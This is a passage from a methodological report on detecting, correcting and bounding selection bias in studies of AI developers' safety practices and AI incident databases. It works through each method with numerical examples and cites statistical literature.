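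A positive result may reflect confounding or differences in reporting rather than selection. The method also misses selection that depends only on the outcome being studied. If serious accidents force companies to close but lawsuits don't, the lawsuit data will show no association, however distorted the accident figures are.

### Bunching below a legal threshold

California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A researcher might compare companies just above that threshold with companies just below it, since they should otherwise be similar. The comparison fails if companies keep their revenue below the threshold to avoid the requirement, because the careless ones may be the most eager to do so.

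The economist Justin McCrary published a test for this in 2008. It requires revenue figures for many companies near the threshold. The researcher estimates how densely companies are packed on each side, allowing for large companies being rarer than small ones, and checks for a jump at the threshold. Suppose that 80 companies have revenue within $50 million of the threshold and that about half should be on each side. If 60 are below it, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If there are only eight companies, six or more would be below it by chance about one time in seven.

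Eight may be optimistic for developers of the largest models. A company that triples its revenue every year can go from $300 million to $900 million without reporting a figure near the line, and private companies often publish no accounts. A jump would also not show how companies had stayed below the line, whether by delaying sales, splitting the business or changing their bookkeeping. The test can't detect movement across the line if equal numbers of companies move in each direction, or any selection far from it.

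### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to overlapping lists. If database A has 120 AI incidents and database B has 80, and 36 are in both, then B has found 30% of the incidents in A. If B finds 30% of all incidents, there must be about 267 in total:

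estimated total = (120 × 80) / 36 = 267

Together, the two databases contain 164 different incidents, so about 103 are missing from both. The researcher needs only the two lists and a way to match their entries.

The calculation assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more or less likely to be in the other. This is doubtful for AI incidents, as fame affects both. Suppose the true total is 400, of which 100 happened at famous developers and 300 at little-known ones:

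| Developers | True incidents | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Little-known | 300 | 60 | 30 | 6 | 300 |
| All together | 400 | 120 | 80 | 36 | 267 |

Within each group, the databases are independent and the estimate is exactly right. When the researcher combines the groups, both databases concentrate on famous developers, so they overlap too much and the estimate misses a third of the incidents. Separating the groups works here only because fame is the sole cause of the excess overlap and the researcher can observe it.

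The real databases probably share sources as well as an interest in famous companies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It describes their sources as likely to overlap substantially. If they do, an estimate that treats the databases as independent would tend to be too low. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single research site. Its overlap with another database might depend mainly on whether that database uses the same site.

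Failing to match records of the same incident raises the estimate instead. Matches can be missed because the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title, while the OECD monitor tends to include composite stories alongside single incidents. If a researcher in the first example failed to recognise nine of the 36 shared incidents, the estimated total would rise from 267 to 356. Databases also differ in what they count. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 657 entries in the AI Incident Database in May 2024 and 905 in AIAAIC, another public database, which also accepts controversies. A researcher can't use these totals to estimate how much both databases have missed without knowing how many entries match.

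Researchers in other fields use more than two lists and model how the chance of being recorded varies. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) accounts for the number of deaths in each incident. It estimates that existing records contain 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, which is consistent with large disasters being easier to notice. Severe AI accidents are probably easier to notice too, so a model for AI accidents would need some measure of severity.

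No version of the method can count incidents that had no chance of entering any of the lists, such as a false tip to the police that the developer never discloses. Even a good estimate of the total would not show whether safer developers had fewer incidents, unless the researcher could make separate estimates for developers with and without the practice.

### Why a negative result from a small sample is weak evidence

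Studies of AI developers often cover only nine to 30 developers, which is too few for most of these tests. The nine companies in both editions of the transparency index lost 6.1 points on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 37 to a rise of 31. If they were a random sample of developers, a 95% confidence interval for the average change would run from a fall of 22 points to a rise of ten. That interval includes both the headline fall of 17 points and no change, so the data can't rule out either.

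A sample of 30 isn't much better when accidents are uncommon. Suppose a researcher traces 15 developers that are still open and 15 that have closed, and finds that three in each group had a serious accident. The accident rates are identical, but a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from −29 to +29 percentage points. Closed developers could have more than twice the accident rate of open ones, and a study of this size would often fail to detect the difference.

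Finding out whether the practice changes a developer's chance of surviving an accident is even harder, because only six developers had one. Suppose three of the six used the practice and stayed open, while the three that didn't use it closed. That is the most extreme result possible with three developers in each group, but Fisher's exact test still gives a p-value of 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With those numbers, the test couldn't detect even the largest distortion.

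Running several tests for distortion on the same small sample raises the risk of a false alarm. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%. A researcher who reports only the test that found distortion introduces selection bias into their own results.

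## When can the distortion be corrected?

A researcher who knows that a sample is distorted may still be unable to correct it. Correction is easiest when the researcher has recorded everything that affects which developers end up in the sample, and hardest when something unrecorded affects both inclusion and accidents.

### Weighting the survivors

In Case B of the earlier example, the practice cuts accidents by two thirds, but the odds ratio among survivors is 0.97 instead of 0.26. Anyone who knows the four chances of survival can undo this by dividing each group of survivors by its chance:

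| Group | Survivors | Chance of survival | Weight | Original number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with an accident | 30 | 60% | 1.67 | 50 |
| Users without one | 360 | 80% | 1.25 | 450 |
| Non-users with an accident | 30 | 20% | 5 | 150 |
| Non-users without one | 350 | 100% | 1 | 350 |

The weighted odds ratio is 0.26 again. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting, and *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) credits the idea to a 1952 paper on surveys by Horvitz and Thompson. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018) gives the example of a person who had a 20% chance of selection. That person also represents the 80% of similar people who were left out, so the method adds four copies of that person. In Case B, each surviving non-user that had an accident represents itself and four others like it that closed.

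Writing P(A | B) for the chance of A when B is true, the condition for weighting is:

P(in sample | everything about the developer) = P(in sample | recorded features) > 0

In words, developers with the same recorded features must have the same chance of inclusion, and that chance can't be zero. The recorded features can include the practice and the accident, as they do in Case B.

*Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) warns against weighting when some groups had effectively no chance of entering the sample. If all 150 non-users who had an accident had closed, there would be nobody left to weight. The 2025 AI Agent Index excluded agents that failed its impact test by design, so no weighting of its 30 agents can describe the excluded ones. A group can also be missing by chance when the population is small. With 20 developers in the same proportions as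 the 1,000, three non-users would have an accident, and there is a 51% chance that none of the three would survive.

A researcher can't work out the chances of survival from the survivors alone, because the same 770 developers would be in business today if none had ever closed and the practice had almost no effect. Knowing how many developers started out isn't enough to correct the distortion. A researcher who learns that there were 500 users and 500 non-users can calculate that 78% of users and 76% of non-users survived. But weighting by those rates multiplies the counts of users with and without accidents by one number, and both counts of non-users by another, so the odds ratio stays at 0.97.

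*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) estimates the unknown chances of selection using a second sample from the same population, in which everyone's chance of selection is known. A safety researcher could do something similar by tracing a random sample of closed developers through court records, archived websites and former employees. In Case B, 230 developers closed. Say the researcher traces 50 of them and finds four users with an accident, 20 users without one and 26 non-users with an accident. Each of the 50 represents 4.6 closed developers, and adding these weighted counts to the survivors gives an odds ratio of 0.25. Tracing 50 developers is much less work than tracing all 230, but it requires a full list of closed developers to sample from, and the companies that leave a trail may differ from those that don't.

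Mistakes matter most where the weights are large. If the researcher believed that 30% of non-users survived an accident, instead of 20%, the odds ratio would be 0.39. At 10%, it would be 0.13. *Demystifying Double Robustness* also found that large weights make estimates unstable. In one of its simulations, which used a wrong model for the weights, the bias increased with sample size.

In a more encouraging example from genetics, *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* describes weights that brought the make-up of a sample close to UK census figures. The weighted analysis found some new genetic associations. A close match with the census shows that the weights work for the features the census records, but it is little evidence that they correct for anything else that affects who takes part.

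### Standardising by size

Sometimes a researcher can do without the chances of inclusion and use a simple count of the target population. Imagine 200 large developers and 800 small ones, half of each using a practice. A study includes all the large developers but only 50 of the small ones:

| | Users with an accident | Non-users with an accident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 of 100 (6%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 24 points |
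| Small | 5 of 25 (20%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 12 points |
| Whole sample | 11 of 125 (8.8%) | 38 of 125 (30.4%) | 21.6 points |

The practice works better at large developers, which make up 80% of the sample but only 20% of the population. Standardisation keeps the rates within each size group and weights them by that group's share of the population. The gap is then 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 12, or 14.4 points, a third less than in the unadjusted sample.

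The correction works if, among developers of the same size that made the same choice about the practice, those with accidents are as likely to be in the sample as those without:

P(in sample | size, practice, accident) = P(in sample | size, practice) > 0

A developer's size measured before the accidents is more likely to pass this test than its current valuation. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) says that the outside figures must come from a census or a probability sample. For AI developers, the closest substitute may be a business register in which someone has identified the AI companies.

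### When only the accident affects inclusion

In Case A, accidents close companies but the practice has no influence on which ones close:

P(in sample | practice, accident) = P(in sample | accident)

The sample loses 80% of the accidents in both groups, but the odds ratio is still 0.26. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, cite a 1951 paper by Cornfield for this property and give a general test for when selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Small departures from the condition may cause little bias. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* reports a health survey in which the odds ratio between smoking and having a bowel examination was 0.76 among people who agreed to have their records linked and 0.69 among everyone surveyed.

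Epidemiologists rely on the same property in case-control studies. They start with people who have a disease (the cases), choose some people who don't (the controls), and compare how many in each group had been exposed to the suspected cause. Selecting people by disease status doesn't bias the odds ratio. A researcher could likewise study all 200 developers in the full population that had an accident and one in five of the 800 that didn't. The cases would be 50 users and 150 non-users, and the controls 90 users and 70 non-users. Dividing 50/150 by 90/70 gives an odds ratio of 0.26 from 360 developers instead of 1,000, and the reduction in sample size is far greater when accidents are rare.

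This kind of selection distorts accident rates, but one extra fact can be enough to recover them. Suppose a compulsory reporting scheme had recorded that 200 of the original 1,000 developers in Case A had an accident, but not who used the practice. Of the 40 surviving developers with an accident, ten were users. If survival depends only on whether a developer had an accident, a quarter of all 200 were users too, which gives 50 users and 150 non-users. The same method splits the 800 developers without an accident into 450 users and 350 non-users. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove a general version of this result in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*.

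Bareinboim and Pearl showed that it is also enough to know how common the practice was. If half of the original developers used it, the researcher needs a number k that makes the two groups equal when it multiplies the surviving accidents:

10k + 450 = 30k + 350

The answer is k = 5, which again restores all four numbers. But the result is sensitive to the estimate of how many used the practice. If the researcher thought that 52% had, k would be 3.1 and the gap in accident rates would be 14.7 points instead of 20. By comparison, undercounting the accidents by a tenth would still give a gap of about 18 points. In Case B the equation becomes 30k + 360 = 30k + 350, which has no solution, so the researcher would at least learn that something besides accidents had affected survival.

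### What a case-control study of AI incidents would need

Incident databases could supply the cases. *Whose Risks Count?* identifies the organisation that provided or deployed the system in each of its incidents. But the databases lack controls, and comparing incidents with one another is a poor substitute.

*The Agent Incident Registry* has 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action. Real harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about agents that need a person's approval. But all but two of the records about approval-gated agents were vulnerabilities or demonstrations that security researchers reported, which rarely hurt anyone, so the difference isn't good evidence that approval prevents most harm. The registry has no matched systems without incidents, and its authors say that it can't be used to estimate how well safeguards work.

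Suitable controls are systems that would have entered the database if they had had an accident. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* describes the purpose of controls as showing how common the exposure is in the population that produced the cases. A well-known study of coffee and pancreatic cancer probably chose its controls badly. According to *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, they were other hospital patients of the same doctors. Their own illnesses may have made them cut down on coffee, which would make coffee look more dangerous than it is. An AI researcher could make the opposite mistake by recruiting controls from an industry safety group. If 80% of those controls used the practice, instead of the 56% in the example, the odds ratio would fall from 0.26 to 0.08.

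Press reports cover famous developers more than others, and famous developers may also use the practice more often, so the controls should be about as well known as the cases.

Taking controls only from a list of companies now trading can also distort the result. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* requires that, among those who reach the end of the study without the event, the chance of becoming a control doesn't depend on the exposure, after allowing for recorded differences. Case B doesn't meet this condition because a fifth of the accident-free users closed. Even so, a researcher who found all 200 accidents and took controls only from the surviving companies would get an odds ratio of 0.32, which is much closer to 0.26 than the 0.97 from survivors alone. If money is short, finding the accidents at closed companies should therefore come first.

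The meaning of the result depends on when the controls are chosen. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, explains that controls who are still free of the event at the end give the odds ratio, while controls drawn from everyone at the start give the ratio of the two risks. In the example, half of the developers at the start were users, so the second design gives 50/150 divided by 1, or 0.33, which is the ratio of 10% to 30%. Researchers can also choose controls at the moment each accident happens, which gives a ratio of accident rates per unit of time. This design suits studies of AI systems that constantly enter and leave the market.

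As with Uber, the researcher also has to know what each developer was doing before the accident and what its controls were doing on the same date.

Correcting the distortion is probably most practical for driverless cars. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often incidents get reported. Driverless cars are an exception because reporting is compulsory and incident rates per distance travelled are available.

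### Heckman's two-step model

Weighting fails if something that nobody recorded affects both inclusion and the outcome. Reckless management might cause expensive accidents and also make a company refuse to answer surveys. Heckman's selection model tries to correct for such a factor without measuring it. It has two equations:

outcome: Y = βX + u

inclusion: a developer is in the sample if γZ + v > 0

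Y is the outcome, such as the cost of accidents. X contains the practice and other recorded influences on the outcome, and β is the effect the researcher wants. Z contains the recorded influences on inclusion, and γ their strength. The unrecorded influences are u and v. Heckman's model assumes that they jointly follow a normal distribution, with a correlation ρ. If u has standard deviation σ and v has standard deviation 1, the average outcome among the developers in the sample is:

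βX + ρσ × φ(γZ)/Φ(γZ)

The fraction is the inverse Mills ratio, the selection term that researchers use to test for distortion. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) thus turned a problem of missing outcomes into one of a missing variable. The correction uses the same two steps as that test, and the regression's standard errors need adjusting because the ratio is an estimate.

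Heckman distinguished censored samples, where the data allow an estimate of the chance of inclusion, from truncated samples, where they don't. A survey with a complete mailing list is censored, while a directory of live companies is truncated, so researchers can't apply Heckman's method to the directory alone.

Heckman applied the model to married women's work, where wages are observed only for women who have a job. He found evidence of selection bias in estimates of how much women worked, but little in estimates of their hourly wages. He also noted that having children could appear to lower wages among working women only because it affects who works.

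### A variable that affects inclusion but not accidents

An example shows why the model needs such a variable in Z. Suppose a practice has no effect on the cost of accidents, and users have a 90% chance of being in the sample while non-users have a 20% chance. The inverse Mills ratios are then 0.20 and 1.40. If ρ is −0.5, the users in the sample average 0.10 standard deviations below the true mean cost and the non-users 0.70 below it, so the practice seems to raise costs by 0.60 standard deviations. If only the practice predicts inclusion, the ratio varies only with use of the practice, and a regression can't separate the effect of the practice from the effect of selection.

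Suppose instead that the 90% chance applies only to users who know the researcher, and that other users have a 50% chance. These other users have a ratio of 0.80 and an average 0.40 below the mean. Knowing the researcher can't change what an accident costs, so the gap of 0.30 between the two groups of users must come from selection. Their ratios differ by 0.60, so each unit of the ratio lowers the average by 0.5. Adding 0.5 times each group's ratio to its average, for users and non-users alike, removes the false effect.

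In reality, companies that know a safety researcher may be more careful than others. In a survey, the researcher can create a better variable by choosing half of the developers at random to receive a personal phone call or a payment. Either one makes a developer more likely to answer and can't affect past accidents.

Survivorship bias is much harder to correct. A slump in a parent company's other business may close an AI unit for reasons unrelated to its safety, as the pandemic might have done at Uber. But the same slump could also affect accidents by reducing the unit's safety budget. The state of the investment market when a start-up runs out of money has the same weakness.

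The normality assumption also causes trouble. The standard model assumes the same spread for all developers, but in the earlier example the fast developers' false advantage of 0.73 came from their wider spread. The model's coefficient on the inverse Mills ratio should be 1 for the cautious developers and 2 for the fast ones. Using a single value between 1 and 2 for both groups leaves a false advantage of 0.29 to 0.51. The model therefore works badly for the kind of practice Denrell warned about, unless the researcher allows the spread to differ.

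### How management researchers have used the model

Researchers who study companies have often applied Heckman's method without a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, reviewed 165 papers published in leading strategy and organisation journals between 1995 and 2016, and only 54 claimed to have one. In simulations without such a variable, the method was often less reliable than ordinary regression, which did better when the unrecorded influences weren't normally distributed.

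Certo, Busenbark and colleagues (2016), in *Sample selection bias and Heckman models in strategic management research*, found other misunderstandings in 63 articles. Many authors treated an insignificant coefficient on the selection term as proof that there was no bias, but a badly specified model can produce that result even when there is bias. A significant coefficient doesn't prove bias either. In their simulations, ordinary regression gave the right effect whenever the practice being studied didn't predict who was in the sample. Some authors also used the method to correct for confounding in general, which it doesn't remove.

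When no suitable variable exists, Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) recommend fixing ρ at several plausible values and seeing how the result changes. In the example above, the practice appears to raise costs by 0.60 if ρ is 0, by 0.30 if ρ is −0.25, and not at all if ρ is −0.5. *Sample Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions* (2022) drops the normality assumption and gives a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. Its version of Heckman's model fitted wage data for women without a college education, but not for college-educated women.

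Busenbark, Yoon and colleagues (2022) are less worried about omitted variables in general. In their simulation, only the most pervasive ones changed the conclusions much. They also found that only very strong instruments, perhaps unrealistically strong ones, reduced the bias noticeably. The extra variable in Heckman's model does a similar job to an instrument, so a weak one is unlikely to help much. For AI developers, Heckman's method seems worth using in surveys with random reminders but hard to justify in studies of survival.

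### What a causal diagram can settle

Weighting requires a number for each developer's chance of inclusion. A group of computer scientists has worked out what a researcher can recover from a diagram alone, with arrows showing what influences what but not how strongly. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if the diagram and the biased data together determine its value. Their main theorem concerns the accident rates of users and non-users. A researcher can recover these from the sample alone if and only if the diagram implies that:

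P(in sample | practice, accident) = P(in sample | practice)

An expensive practice that puts some companies out of business meets this condition, provided that accidents and their other causes don't affect which companies are included. When the condition isn't met, no technique can correct the distortion without further assumptions.

Outside data can help if the researcher has a set of features, z, that meets two requirements. Comparing developers with the same z must remove the confounding, and within each combination of practice and z, accidents must be unrelated to inclusion. For features that the practice doesn't affect, the accident rate if every developer used the practice is then:

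sum over z of P(accident | practice, z, in sample) × P(z)

The first factor comes from the biased sample, and P(z) comes from data outside it. Applying the same formula to non-users gives the rate that would occur if nobody used the practice.

In a diagram where developer size has arrows to testing, accidents and inclusion, and testing has an arrow to accidents, the sample alone isn't enough to recover the effect of testing on accidents, because large developers are overrepresented and have different accident rates. Size meets both requirements, so the effect can be recovered with a count of large and small developers in the population, using the standardisation formula from the earlier example.

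In the other diagram, Case A, testing affects accidents and accidents affect survival. The 840 survivors could come from 1,000 developers of which 160 closed after accidents, with true accident rates of 10% and 30%. They could equally be all the developers that ever existed, with rates of 2.2% and 7.9%. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to prove that recovery is impossible. A count of accidents helps, but a count of developers by size doesn't, because accidents still affect survival. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) states the general rule that a causal effect isn't recoverable from biased data if the outcome directly affects selection. In *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016), the condition for recovery failed in all three diagrams of how cases enter road-safety data.

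Case B adds an arrow from testing to survival, so the diagram no longer guarantees that even the odds ratio is correct. It may still be correct, as it was when the effects of testing and accidents on survival multiplied, but a diagram can't show whether they multiply.

*Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) considers diagrams in which the researcher has recorded every variable. The effect of a practice can then be recovered from the sample alone only if inclusion doesn't depend on the outcome or on any of its causes, apart from those that act entirely through the practice. This condition would fail if money both prevented accidents and kept a company open. *Identification of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2019) proves that an existing algorithm finds every effect that can be recovered from biased data alone.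 If the algorithm fails, a better method won't help, and the researcher needs better data.

The outside data don't always have to cover every feature. *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, by Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, gives the example of a drug study in a hospital. A genetic condition confounds the comparison, while headaches affect who goes to the hospital. Researchers need to know how common headaches are in the population, but can study the genetic condition in the hospital's patients alone. Engineers' experience could similarly confound a study of AI developers. If only company size affects inclusion, the researcher can ask the sampled companies about their engineers' experience and needs outside figures only for size.

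Heckman's model can correct for unrecorded influences that a diagram alone can't, because it adds assumptions about the form of the equations and the distribution of the errors. It is therefore consistent with these theorems. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) covers assumptions of both kinds. It proves that the average effect is recoverable exactly when any two possible worlds with different effects would also differ in either the biased sample or the outside data on recorded features.

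The diagram is the weak point because, as Bareinboim and colleagues admit, drawing one requires a lot of knowledge. A missing arrow can make an unrecoverable effect look recoverable. Someone who forgot that accidents make developers famous might standardise a sample of famous developers by size and trust the result. The theory is more useful before a study than after it, because researchers can use it to identify which outside data to collect while the records still exist.

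### Which filters could meet the conditions

Survival is the hardest of the four filters to correct for, because accidents may close companies directly and closed companies leave few records. Size is easier to correct for if the researcher can measure it before the accidents. Non-response is also easier, because the researcher has a list of who refused, while a directory of survivors omits the companies that closed. Correcting for age mostly requires the right dates, as long as the records include withdrawn systems.

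| Filter | Condition it would have to meet | Outside data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | For the odds ratio, an accident cuts the chance of survival by the same proportion with and without the practice. Otherwise, the researcher must know each group's chance of survival. | Evidence about how accidents affect closure, or a random sample of closed developers with their practices and accidents. If only accidents affect survival, a count of all accidents restores the rates. |
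| Size or fame | Among developers of the same size and fame that made the same choice about the practice, an accident doesn't change the chance of inclusion. The sample includes some developers of every type. | The number of developers of each type, with size and fame measured before the accidents. |
| Participation | Recorded features explain who answers, or something that can't affect accidents, such as a random reminder, changes who answers. | The recorded features of every developer invited, including those that refused. |
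| Age | Among systems of the same age with the same recorded features, those that drop out of observation are no more likely to fail than the others. | Dates of release, adoption of the practice, failure and withdrawal for all systems, including those no longer available. |

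## What can be concluded when it cannot be corrected?

When nobody can correct a distorted sample, the data may still rule out some answers. A researcher can then report the range that remains, which econometricians call partial identification. The simplest version, as Manski (2026) describes it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, assumes nothing about the missing cases.

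### Worst-case bounds

In Case B of the earlier example, 390 of the 500 users of a safety practice stay open, and so do 380 of the 500 non-users. Each group of survivors has 30 accidents. Suppose the researcher knows how many developers of each kind started out, but has no accident records for the 110 users and 120 non-users that closed. The accident rate in either group is:

P(accident) = P(accident | open) × P(open) + P(accident | closed) × P(closed)

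The researcher knows every term on the right-hand side except P(accident | closed), which must lie between 0 and 1. The rate among users is therefore between 30 in 500, if none of the closed users had an accident, and 140 in 500, if all of them did.

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rate, users | 6% | 28% | 10% |
| Accident rate, non-users | 6% | 30% | 30% |
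| Reduction due to the practice | −22 points | +24 points | +20 points |

The range for each group is as wide as the share of the group that is missing, which is 22 points for users and 24 for non-users. The range for the reduction is as wide as the two shares together, or 46 points. The same extremes put the odds ratio anywhere from 0.15 to 6.1, so the data are compatible with the practice either preventing most accidents or causing them.

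Studying 10,000 developers in the same proportions would give the same range. Narrowing it takes either a different kind of data or an assumption, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

A single outside figure can narrow the range a little. Suppose an official count shows that the 1,000 developers had 200 accidents in total, without naming the developers that had them. The survivors had 60, so the closed developers had 140. Only 120 of the closed developers were non-users, so users had at least 20 of those accidents. The reduction must now lie between −16 and +20 points.

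Assumptions can narrow the range much further, but they can also be wrong. Dominitz and Manski suggest limiting how far the missing cases may differ from the observed ones. If the researcher assumes that accident rates among closed and surviving developers differ by at most 30 points, the reduction lies between −8 and +9 points. This range excludes the true answer, because every closed non-user had an accident and the real difference among non-users is 92 points. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

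The usual complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar analysis for surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. The complaint is fair for some AI data. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 of the 23 developers its researchers approached, and those 13 averaged 41 out of 100. The average for all 23 could be anything from 23 to 66.

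The bounds are much more useful when few cases are missing. If only 25 developers in each group had closed, leaving 45 accidents among surviving users and 130 among surviving non-users, the reduction would lie between 12 and 22 points. The researcher could then say that the practice was associated with fewer accidents, knowing nothing about the closed companies except their number.

### Lee's bounds

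A narrower range is possible if the practice affects survival in only one direction. David Lee developed the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008) to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Applicants were assigned at random, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. After four years, worst-case bounds on its wage effect ran from −75% to +80%. Lee's method narrowed the range to between −3.7% and +11.2%, even after allowing for chance.

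Suppose that a practice reassures customers and never drives a company out of business, and that 450 of 500 companies that use it survive, compared with 400 of 500 that don't. If the two groups were alike to begin with, about 400 of the surviving users would have survived anyway, and the other 50 survived because of the practice. The researcher wants to remove those 50, because they have no counterparts among the surviving non-users, but can't tell which they are. Lee's method instead trims the 50 users with the worst outcomes, then puts them back and trims the 50 with the best.

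Suppose 60 of the surviving users and 100 of the surviving non-users had an accident. The accident rate among the 400 users left after removing 50 is 2.5% if all 50 had accidents and 15% if none did. The non-users' rate is 25%, so the practice reduces the accident rate by 10 to 22.5 percentage points. Lee's bounds apply only to developers who would survive with or without the practice. Worst-case bounds on the same data apply to all 1,000 developers and would put the reduction between −2 and 28 points.

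In Case B the one-direction assumption fails. The practice causes a fifth of its accident-free users to close, but it also keeps open some developers that would have closed after an accident. These effects nearly cancel out, so 78% of users survive, compared with 76% of non-users. Someone who applied Lee's method anyway would trim only ten of the 390 surviving users and conclude that the practice reduces accidents by between 0 and 2.6 points.

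That range is narrow because the survival rates are similar, but it can easily be wrong. Suppose that the practice never causes an accident and that, among developers with the same accident history, surviving with the practice is unrelated to surviving without it. The true reduction among developers that would survive either way is then 5.3 points. In an example from *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), Lee's bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 although the true effect is zero. Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable when the researcher observes only the treatment, the outcome and who is in the sample.

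Lee explains, citing work by Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin, that the assumption can be dropped when the two survival rates add up to more than 100%. In Case B, 76% of developers would survive without the practice and 22% would close with it, so at least 54% would survive either way. That is at least 270 of the survivors in each group. Each group had 30 accidents, so the accident rate among these developers is between 0 and 11%, with or without the practice. The reduction is therefore between −11 and +11 points, a range that includes the 5.3 but doesn't show whether the practice helps.

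### Developers that would survive either way

The reason to estimate an effect for such an unusual group is that some outcomes of closed companies don't exist. A developer that closed in 2024 has no accident rate in 2026, and counting it as zero would make a practice that bankrupted every developer that used it look perfectly safe. Worst-case bounds make sense for outcomes that exist but are unknown, such as an accident the developer had in 2023, whose record somebody could in principle find.

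*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposes a general framework for this problem. It groups cases by what would happen to them with and without the treatment, so the treatment can't change which group a case belongs to. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) illustrates the framework with an invented drug trial that measures quality of life two years later.

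| Type of patient | Share | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Lives only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – |
| Lives only without the drug | 20% | – | 800 |
| Dies either way | 20% | – | – |

Patients who take the drug and survive have an average quality-of-life score of 700, because two thirds of them are frail people whom the drug saved. Patients who survive without it average 750. The drug therefore seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it raises it by 200 for patients who would survive either way, the only ones whose scores with and without the drug can be compared. A safety practice that rescued accident-prone developers could get a bad reputation in the same way.

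The main objection is that nobody can identify these people. A researcher sees each patient or developer either with the treatment or without it, and *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that even randomisation doesn't reveal who would survive either way. The statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised this objection in a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, speaking of a vaccine's effect on people who would catch HIV with or without it: "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra, whose team had made this type of effect the main analysis of a vaccine trial, replied that he was uncomfortable with the suggestion that everyone should run from the method.

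In *Conditional separable effects*, Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) add that the group that would survive either way may be very unusual, or may not exist. This seems a serious problem for AI policy, because the developers in that group are probably the rich ones, and a regulator has to make rules for the others too. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* likewise describes the role of effects in this group in decisions as unclear when the group is small or empty.

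Stensrud and colleagues propose splitting the treatment into a part that affects the outcome and a part that affects survival. For AI developers, these could be the testing itself and its cost. A regulator could separate them in an experiment by paying for some developers' tests, then compare accidents among developers that stay open. This approach assumes that the testing itself has no effect on survival. That could hold if companies close only because of cost, but not if testing prevents accidents that would have closed them. An experiment could show that this assumption is false, which is not the case for the assumptions behind principal stratification.

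### How strong would the selection have to be?

Instead of asking what the missing cases could contain, a researcher can start with a published result and ask how much selection it would take to produce it from nothing. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, give a formula for this. They suppose that some unrecorded feature is related to both the outcome and inclusion in the sample. In each of the two groups being compared, call r the largest factor by which the feature changes the risk of the outcome. Call s the largest factor by which it is more common among included cases than excluded ones, or the reverse in the other group. The bias is then at most the product of two terms, one for each group, of the form:

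r × s / (r + s − 1)

If all four numbers are equal, the smallest value that could turn no effect into an observed risk ratio of R is:

√R + √(R − √R)

The recall study by Lee and colleagues found that AI medical devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Recalls are rare enough for the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio, and the formula gives 2.7. Selection could therefore explain the whole result only if all four associations were about 2.7, or if larger ones made up for smaller ones. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.6, the formula gives 1.8.

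Whether that is plausible depends on how some AI devices come to be missing from the FDA's list. Hardware is one feature that might matter, since Ren and colleagues found recalls almost six times as common among devices that include it. With r at 5.8 in both groups, s would need to be about 1.9. Hardware would then have to be almost twice as common on the list as off it among devices without validation, and the reverse among validated devices. It's hard to see why the FDA's search for AI terms would pick up devices with hardware more often in one group and less often in the other.

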